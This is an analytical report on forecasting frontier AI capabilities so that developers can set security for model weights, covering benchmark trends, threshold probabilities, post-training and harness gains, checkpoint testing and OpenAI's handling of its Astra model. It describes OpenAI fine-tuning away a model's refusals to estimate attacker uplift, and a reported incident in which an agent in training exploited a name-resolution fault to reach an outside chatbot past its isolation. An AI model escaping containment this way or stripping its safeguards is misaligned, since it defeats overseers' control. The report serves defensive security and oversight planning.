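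The Cybench forecast was probably further off than the table suggests. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best models to reach 90 percent around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to April 2029. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the cybersecurity chapter of Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 89 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent in February 2026, before the interval began. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but Opus 4.6 would have scored 87.5 percent even if it had failed the other five.

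Pimpale and colleagues had noticed a possible reason in advance. On SWE-bench, better tools made a large difference because many teams had competed to improve their scores. On Cybench, the low and high forecasts were close together, and they suggested this was because far fewer people had tried to raise scores. When few people have worked seriously on drawing out a dangerous ability, forecasts of it mostly extrapolate from weak attempts and are likely to be too low.

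Forecasters also overestimate progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project checked its own scenario of rapid AI progress. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5 percent. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports errors in both directions among 413 survey participants. Cybench scores rose faster than their combined forecast, while even some of the most accurate forecasters predicted SWE-bench scores that were too high.

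Faulty tests may explain part of the shortfall on SWE-bench. According to a 2026 report in The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had checks that rejected correct solutions. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the models' skill perfectly and still gotten the score wrong.

### Trends that skip the single model

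Another approach is to ignore the details of the planned run and extrapolate the capabilities of the best models to the date it will end. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the most widely used trend for this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The trend tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

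The horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on which years a forecaster uses. The table starts with a 12-hour horizon, about what Claude Opus 4.6 had in February 2026, and projects it 16 months ahead using three of METR's doubling times. In the earlier timeline, 16 months separate the first decision from the end of the run.

| Years used | Doubling time | Growth in 16 months | Forecast horizon |
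|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 5.6× | About 67 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 13× | About 160 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 44× | About 530 hours |

The forecasts range from less than two to about thirteen weeks of full-time work. More recent estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at around four months, close to the figure in the middle row. In March 2026, METR found that an error in its method had modestly inflated recent values, so the 89-day figure is probably somewhat too short.

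None of the three forecasts could be checked with METR's current tests. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview measured "at least" 16 hours. Developers can still extrapolate the trend, but they can no longer tell whether the latest models follow it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has been steadier. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, and a later estimate put the rate at 14. The best score went from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. But Epoch AI also found that progress was about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, which puts the earlier rate at roughly 8 points a year. A forecast that extended the earlier trend 16 months past April 2024 would have been about 9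 points too low.

The index is made from benchmarks, so it needs new ones as models master the old. Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated in September 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored 100 percent on Cybench (*Section 3*), so that test can no longer distinguish between the best models' cybersecurity capabilities, even though the general index is still rising.

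Trend forecasts have an important advantage over scaling laws because they are based on finished models, so they already include the usual gains from post-training and tools, which can be large. They work best for a developer whose models normally keep pace with the frontier and whose next run is of ordinary size. For a much larger run, the developer should combine the trend with a forecast from its own trial models and look for an explanation if the two differ widely.

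### From a forecast to a chance of crossing the line

A security team needs to know how likely the finished model is to be dangerous, which depends on the forecast's error as well as its central value. Take an invented example in which a developer predicts that its model will score 60 on a test of cyberattack skills and considers a model dangerous at 75. If errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the chance of reaching the danger line is

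*P* = 1 − Φ((75 − 60) / *s*),

where *s* is the standard error of the forecast and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. About two-thirds of results should fall within one standard error of the prediction.

| Standard error | Distance to the line, in standard errors | Chance of scoring 75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 30 | 0.5 | 31% |

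The expected capability is the same in every row, but doubling the standard error from 10 to 20 more than triples the chance that the weights will be dangerous. A developer with a less precise forecast therefore needs to prepare more protection, even though it expects an equally capable model. The chance needed to justify a security measure depends on the measure's cost and how much harm a theft could do.

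The rule applies only when the prediction is below the line. If the developer predicted 80, the chance of crossing the line would be 69 percent with a standard error of 10 and 60 percent with a standard error of 20. That small drop is hardly a reason to relax security, since the model would still probably be dangerous.

The standard error of a forecast made a year ahead is probably closer to 20 points than to 10. Pimpale and colleagues' method had an error of 9.5 points when they tested it on past models. Its forecasts for January 2026 missed by 6 points on SWE-bench, 16 on Cybench and 24 on RE-Bench (as a percentage of the highest score they thought possible). The root mean square of those misses is 17 points. Three results are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that short tests on past data make forecasts look more accurate than they are. With a standard error of 17 points, the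 chance of crossing in the example is 19 percent.

Forecasts that tend to miss in one direction need a different correction. If predictions of cyber skill are usually 16 points too low, as the one for Cybench was, the developer should expect a score of 76, and with a standard error of 10 the chance of crossing the threshold is over 50 percent. One miss doesn't prove that the next forecast will be low by the same amount. Correcting for half of that miss would give a prediction of 68 and a 24 percent chance of crossing.

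The normal curve also underestimates the chance of crossing the threshold because it doesn't account for sudden jumps in capability. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new training method adds 20 points, about as much as o3 added on FrontierMath. With a standard error of 10 points, the chance of crossing is 7 percent without the jump and 69 percent with it. The overall chance is 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 69%, or about 13 percent, nearly double the original estimate.

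The developer can recalculate the chance as it learns more. In month 0 of the earlier timeline, it has only general trends and the results of older models, so it might use a standard error of 20, which gives a 23 percent chance, and begin preparing. If small trial runs in month 6 still point to a score of 60 and reduce the standard error to 10, the chance falls to 7 percent, and the developer can reconsider the more expensive measures. If it had waited for the trial runs before starting, it would have been too late to complete a twelve-month upgrade to SL3.

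## How much do fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and tools add to a trained model?

A forecast of what the base model can do after pretraining alone understates what a thief could do with the stolen weights. The thief can fine-tune the model, train it further by reinforcement learning, connect it to tools such as a web browser, or let it work longer on each problem. Most of these additions cost a small fraction of what pretraining cost. Some improve results as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, while others add almost nothing, and a developer can only partly predict how much each will help.

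### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare a better score in mathematics with a better score in programming, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted both into a common unit. They called it the compute-equivalent gain, meaning how much more pretraining compute would give the same improvement as a technique applied afterwards. The calculation has four steps:

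1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Apply the technique to the model and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Prompting the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model to reason step by step improved its results on two sets of math problems more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters did. The larger version took about nine times as much compute to train, so the gain from prompting was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute.

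The paper covers tools, prompts, fine-tuning data, methods for choosing among several answers, and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act over many steps). The table shows one example of each.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: a calculator, search engine and others (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
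| Prompts: step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10× |
| Scaffolding: an agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80× |
| Choosing answers: a second model rates 100 attempts | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Data: a small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

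Most of the gains in the paper were above 5 and many were above 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1 percent of pretraining. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier example, 1 percent would be about $250,000, not counting staff and data. High running costs would matter much less to a thief who needed a single working attack than to one who wanted to serve thousands of users. At RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, even a 200-fold increase would raise the price to only about a dollar per thousand tokens.

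The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and researchers who invent a technique tend to test it where it does well. A very high gain may also mean that more pretraining barely helps with the task. One extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text and then taking the most common of many answers, and the paper calls some of these estimates implausible. The gains probably don't multiply, so three techniques that each give a 10× gain are unlikely to give 1,000× together.

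The figures also describe models from 2023 or earlier. Developers now train their models to reason step by step, so a finished model already includes some of these gains. A thief could add more to a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, which lacks them.

### Reasoning training and larger reinforcement-learning runs

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared such models with their likely predecessors. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores and used it to estimate how much more compute each older model would have needed to match the newer one. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9× as much compute to match o1. Across several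 pairs of models and three mathematics and science tests, the central estimate was about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×. The newer models had probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than their predecessors.

If a tenfold gain applied to every skill, it would raise a model's score on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues by 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units. The best models took about eight months to improve by that much.

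Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the model's answers and reward correct ones. Finding software flaws is probably similar, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. The estimates depend on guesses about which older model each reasoning model came from. Roughly half of the gain in one Claude model came from letting it think for longer.

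Reinforcement-learning runs have since grown. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to its successor, o3. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute, which would cost $200,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A developer that set security by total compute would have protected GPT-5 less than the weaker GPT-4.5.

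The coding company Cursor built two models from Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. For the first, Cursor continued pretraining on a large body of mostly computer code, extended the length of text the model could handle, fine-tuned it on selected coding tasks, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a second, better model built from the same Kimi checkpoint with more training and harder practice tasks. That model ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Moonshot could not have measured either model's performance by testing Kimi K2.5 before releasing it.

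A better base model still tends to produce a better final model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small models with 11 different amounts of pretraining compute and then fine-tuned them on puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining scored higher both before and after fine-tuning. The experiments used at most 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, far less than a frontier run, but they suggest that a developer can start from its base-model forecast and add an estimate of later gains.

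### Predicting what reinforcement learning will add

Khatri and colleagues tried to do for reinforcement learning what scaling laws do for pretraining. They fitted a model's pass rate *R* to the compute *C* used in this stage:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling the run approaches, *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. When *B* is 2, about the value for the paper's own training recipe, a run makes 50 percent of its gain by *M*, 80 percent by 2*M* and 94 percent by 4*M*.

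To test the formula, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest of the run. A larger model also followed its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 hours. In a run that combined math and programming, the results for each subject followed a separate curve.

Forecasts for reinforcement learning don't extend nearly as far as those for pretraining. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, while Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a reinforcement learning run from the first half. Their method therefore requires a model that has finished pretraining and begun reinforcement learning, which is too late to choose a level of security. Khatri and colleagues also measured pass rates on problems similar to those used in training, and they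 left agents that act over many steps to future work.

The ceiling *A* depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Some recipes that did better in short runs did worse in long ones. A developer whose run levels off therefore can't assume that the model has reached its limit, because a thief with a better recipe might reach a higher ceiling.

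*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the existing results very well, and both predicted mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the compute. Their predictions for coding and planning were less consistent. With much more compute, the two formulas can give very different answers. If each doubling has been adding 4 points, the simpler formula predicts another 16 points from 16 times the compute, while the S-shaped curve may predict almost none. A developer with results from one modest run may be unable to tell which formula would apply to a state that uses 16 times as much compute.

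*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) goes further and argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning tasks, because a model generates its own training data, which change as it improves, whereas pretraining data stay fixed. This argument does not rule out reliable laws for particular tasks, such as the math problems above. Break-ins that take many steps are less like those problems, so developers should be cautious about forecasting how much reinforcement learning would improve a model's ability to carry them out.

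### What the surrounding software can do

A harness is the software that presents a task to a model, carries out its actions and decides what it can remember. In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The scores compare the model's actions with those of human players, so they are not simply the share of games it solved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same weights had a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other.

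| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differed mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations so that Astra could build on earlier work. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

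OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

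The gap in Astra's scores is an example of an elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does on a test and what it can do. The adapter mostly restored memory that OpenAI's models normally have and the Standard harness withheld, so the gap doesn't show that better software will add 37 points on other tests. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike a defended computer network, and ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of artificial general intelligence. The gap doesn't measure progress between models either. As TNW pointed out, the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent used a different harness for each model.

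The low score is misleading for security purposes because a thief who runs stolen weights controls the software around them and can keep all of the model's reasoning. A developer that relied on a test like the Standard harness would therefore underestimate what the thief could do.

Some evidence suggests similar effects in hacking. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) gave a simulated attacker just eight chip-hours to improve an agent that initially solved 58 percent of a set of security exercises. The agent improved significantly, and repeatedly refining its instructions helped more than letting it try again. Tests that allow many attempts but don't otherwise improve the agent can therefore also miss part of the threat.

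### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong reinforcement-learning skills, could collect specialized data and had a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods.

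They first rewarded the model for answering requests it had learned to refuse. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition exercises in which it had to break into software or recover hidden data.

Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the internal biology tests, and about level with o3 on tests by an outside group. Cybersecurity scores rose so little that the gain could be noise. The model failed every exercise in a simulated network unless it received hints, and other ways of drawing out its ability added four points at most. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b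 Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either field.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small cyber gain mostly to the model's existing abilities and training. It had never refused the cyber exercises, and OpenAI had already given it extensive reinforcement learning. Browsing rarely helped, and most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. This suggests that a developer can estimate an attacker's gain in advance, expecting more where it has deliberately held the model back or done little training, and less where its own post-training has been thorough. In either case, a thief who takes a checkpoint from before post-training would have more room to improve the model.

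The study is weaker evidence about the most an attacker could achieve, because its training data were limited, its scaffolding was simple, and it didn't test additional pretraining, which was a large part of Cursor's method. The authors acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum. They also estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of the professional-level exercises. An attacker trying to break into a live system would probably get caught long before that, but one privately searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts.

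The absolute results are also dated. In 2025, no model OpenAI had tested was close to its High level in cybersecurity. A year later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The same amount of fine-tuning could matter much more for a model that starts near a dangerous threshold.

### Setting protection by what a thief could build

A developer should base its security on the most capable version a thief could build while the weights remain useful, even if the version it tests is much weaker. Measured capabilities are a lower bound, as Davidson and colleagues put it, because later techniques can raise them. Suppose the model in the earlier timeline finishes training in month 16, about eleven months ahead of the best open-weight model. Its weights could then remain useful to a thief until about month 27, so when the developer chooses its security in month 0, it needs to allow for tools and training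 methods that may appear as late as that.

The main objection is that many thieves could not achieve these gains. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's training software, expert data and a large budget, and they still improved the model's cybersecurity abilities only a little. They note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Reinforcement learning is easy to get wrong, and some common recipes Khatri and colleagues tested became unstable in longer runs. Very large models also need expensive hardware just to run.

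This objection is strong when the attackers are amateurs and much weaker when they are at the top of RAND's scale. The table is a rough judgment based on the evidence above.

| Who has the weights | What they could probably add | What would hold them back |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs using a leaked copy | Public methods for removing refusals; free agent software; better prompts | Hardware, data and training experience |
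| A criminal group | Fine-tuning on rented chips; many repeated attempts | Few reinforcement-learning specialists; little data on rare skills |
| A rival AI company or leading state | Further pretraining, large reinforcement-learning runs, expert data | Mainly time and other demands on its chips |

The attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop are therefore also the ones that could improve the weights most. A developer choosing between SL3 and SL4 should ask what a state could build from the weights, since SL3 would probably not keep a state out. For the choice between SL2 and SL3, what a criminal group could build matters more. But if a thief publishes an improved version, people who couldn't have done the training themselves can use it too.

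The developer can reduce some of the uncertainty fairly cheaply before the run. In month 0 it can take its latest finished model, remove the refusals, train it further on the most worrying skills and test it with the best available software. A budget of $1 million, like that of OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, would be about 4 percent of the planned run's computing cost. The difference between the modified model's scores and the original's gives a first estimate of how much to add to the forecast for the next model.

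## What can tests during training reveal, and do they come in time?

Once training has begun, a developer can test checkpoints and replace part of its forecast with measurements. These tests can reveal a dangerous ability before release, while the developer can still pause the run or restrict who uses the model. They usually come too late to build stronger security around the weights, because a checkpoint that shows the ability is already worth stealing.

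### Testing an unfinished model

Three companies' policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared typically schedule tests during training as well as before and after release. A checkpoint test has four steps:

1. Save a copy of the weights at a point chosen in advance.
2. Give the copy a short round of post-training and connect it to suitable tools.
3. Test it for the dangerous ability and project the score to the end of the run.
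4. Report the result to people who can pause the run or strengthen security.

Developers have often spaced these tests by effective compute. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for at least one test for every doubling of effective compute, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The table applies that rule to the earlier timeline's training run, from month 12 to month 16. It assumes that the run proceeds at a steady pace and that the finished model has 15 times its predecessor's effective compute, the lower of the earlier estimates.

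| Effective compute, relative to the predecessor | Month | Time left in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12.5 | 3.5 months |
| 4× | 13.1 | 2.9 months |
| 8× | 14.1 | 1.9 months |
| 15× (end of the run) | 16 | None |

Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the tests bunch early and then leave a gap of nearly two months, just when the weights are becoming most valuable. A developer using this rule should add tests by calendar date in the second half of the run.

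Tests that are run often have to be inexpensive. The EU's code of practice provides for lighter tests between full assessments, at set points such as a given amount of training compute. A developer could run an automated set of tasks every week and call in human experts only when the scores rise sharply. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that are not yet at the frontier, similarly starts with inexpensive tests. But the code may add little testing during training at OpenAI, because the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under EU and Californian law, applies the risk process to released models and only to some in internal use.

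Google DeepMind uses the early-warning tests described earlier, which a model should pass before it becomes dangerous. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's rule that once a model reaches an alert threshold, a corporate body such as the AGI Safety Council reviews and approves a response plan. For weight security, the plan would need to be ready before the alert, because drafting and approving it afterward would use up part of the warning time.

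### Getting a fair result from a checkpoint

A checkpoint from the middle of a run tends to look weaker than it is. Training software normally makes large adjustments to the weights at first and smaller ones towards the end, and the smaller ones bring the loss down further. The developer can correct for this by copying the checkpoint and training the copy briefly with small adjustments while the main run continues. The checkpoint also lacks post-training, so it may have the knowledge to pass a test but fail because it doesn't follow the instructions.

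OpenAI's 2023 framework dealt with the second problem by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous ability first and then testing it with and without safeguards. The score without safeguards is the relevant one for theft. A few days of fine-tuning will achieve less than the full post-training stage, but the developer can estimate the difference from its previous model. Suppose brief fine-tuning brought a late checkpoint of that model to 30 percent on a test, and full post-training later brought it to 45 percent. The developer should expect brief fine-tuning to understate the new model's score by about 15 points too, or by more if it plans a longer reinforcement-learning stage.

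Tests will still miss some of what a model can do. thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no company can draw out everything the internet will find in a model after release, so developers have to extrapolate beyond their own results and set thresholds accordingly. A capable thief could also find capabilities that the developer missed.

### Projecting the score to the end of the run

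A checkpoint's score describes the model as it is now, while the developer needs to protect the model it will have at the end. If scores follow an S-shaped curve like the ones in earlier sections, the developer can convert each pass rate *p* to *x* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute. Two checkpoints are then enough for a projection:

*x*(end) = 2 × *x*(half) − *x*(quarter)

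If the model solves 10 percent of the tasks after a quarter of the run and 20 percent after half, the formula gives 36 percent at the end. Adding 10 percentage points for each doubling of training would give only 30 percent.

The projection is uncertain because, with 100 different tasks at each checkpoint, chance alone could easily have moved the first score by 3 percentage points and the second by 4. The formula doubles the error in the second score, so one standard error either side of the projection gives a range of about 24 to 51 percent. If the developer considers the model dangerous at 50 percent, the model has roughly a one in six chance of reaching that score, even though it has solved only a fifth of the tasks so far. More tasks and a third checkpoint would narrow the range, but they would not account for a change of method later in the run, and the developer would still have to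 add the expected gain from full post-training.

### Who acts on the result

Testers usually can't pause a run themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and management accepts or rejects them, with oversight from a committee of the board. The people responsible for the company's schedule can therefore overrule a warning.

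It helps to agree on the response before the run, while nobody yet knows whether it will be expensive. A developer could decide, for example, that if the projected chance of reaching the danger line exceeds 10 percent, it will freeze all copying of checkpoints within a day and management will decide within a week whether to pause training. Without such a rule, staff may still be debating what a borderline score means when training ends.

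### OpenAI's Astra model

OpenAI found signs of a dangerous ability in Astra while the model was still in development, and published its response. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before, based on tests from the preceding few days and experts' assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Besides exploiting unknown flaws, described earlier, that level covers devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

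OpenAI acted on the doubt without waiting for proof, pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began strengthening the protection and encryption of its model weights, isolating its test environments, and restricting Astra's access to networks and tools. Some of this work was already under way. At a security conference earlier that week, OpenAI staff had described slowing tests while they upgraded the company's security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part, had already exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems.

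Eleven days later, on August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some of Astra's training and tests met the new requirements, but that a significant number of its computing jobs would remain paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. The company moved safety work first. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, saying people would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes." OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, on August 28.

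On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests with experts, it built a complete attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

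OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, lists checkpoint encryption among the measures that by then protected the development of Astra and similar models. OpenAI had also introduced an alignment test that can block a model from internal use.

### What the Astra case shows about timing

The tests worked as a check before release. OpenAI had 27 days between the first warning and the rollout, and it used them to delay parts of the work and add safeguards, which took considerable computing power. It also chose a sensible point to act, because waiting until it was sure that Astra was Critical would have delayed the stricter controls by 25 days.

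The tests came late as protection against theft. By August 7, the weights that produced the alarming results already existed, under security that OpenAI then decided to strengthen. New encryption could protect them only from that day on. OpenAI reported no theft. It did not disclose when Astra first acquired the ability, so outsiders cannot tell whether weights with that ability had the weaker protection for days or months.

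OpenAI strengthened Astra's protection in under four weeks, whereas RAND allows six to twelve months for reaching SL3, so the additions were probably measures that an organization can change quickly, such as encryption, access rights and network barriers. The announcements don't give a security level on RAND's scale. Most of the listed measures were also meant to contain the model, and an insider with permission to handle the weights might get past them.

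OpenAI could have acted on an earlier signal. In February 2026, six months before the warning about Astra, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. If a company starts building protection for the next level when a model reaches the current one, six months is just enough for the fastest upgrade to SL3 and far too little for the hardware that SL4 and SL5 require. Even so, the High result was more useful for planning than the Critical one because it came while the company could still prepare.

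### Reviews before training continues

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI began requiring evidence at fixed points in development. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

These documents are modelled on the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended it to development, including training and fine-tuning. Under a safety case, the developer must show that the risk is acceptable for work to continue, whereas under a capability threshold work continues unless a test shows danger.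 OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop unexpected complexity at each new level of capability.

The guidelines are more specific about who oversees a run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior reviewers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should examine the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. A veto is a stronger check than a recommendation that management can reject. The executives responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent security alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

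The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own isolation systems and find the gaps. This is a good use of an unfinished model, because a checkpoint that breaks through a barrier from inside may reveal a weakness that an outside attacker could also use.

In November, OpenAI tied these reviews to the three stages mentioned earlier, each with its own main protections. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

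| Stage | Who uses the model | Protection OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | Alignment, automatic filters, monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, automatic filters, later investigation |

The first move down the table is large because a model in internal use can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI also collects evidence within the research stage. Its *How we measure alignment* describes how the company counts signs of misbehavior during a reinforcement-learning run and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

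An incident on September 20 shows roughly how fast these controls work. An agent in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers. It has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model can therefore be stopped in seconds or hours, but repairing one gap in the network took eleven days, even with the most important work halted, and reaching a new security level takes months.

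The reviews leave a gap in weight security at the start of training. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and by the time that stage starts, pretraining has already produced a valuable checkpoint. The reviews also focus mainly on whether the model will behave and stay contained. A developer could make them useful against theft by adding to the safety case a projection of what the model will be able to do at the end of the run, and evidence that current security would stop the attackers who would want that model. The developer could make the same case before pretraining, though it would have to rely on forecasts.

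Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the reviews are. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that OpenAI has never published the standard it applies. Even if the company followed its process perfectly, the public would not learn whether a model was safe enough. The post calls on companies to publish their criteria before deciding, which would also stop them from adjusting the standard to fit a model they have already built.

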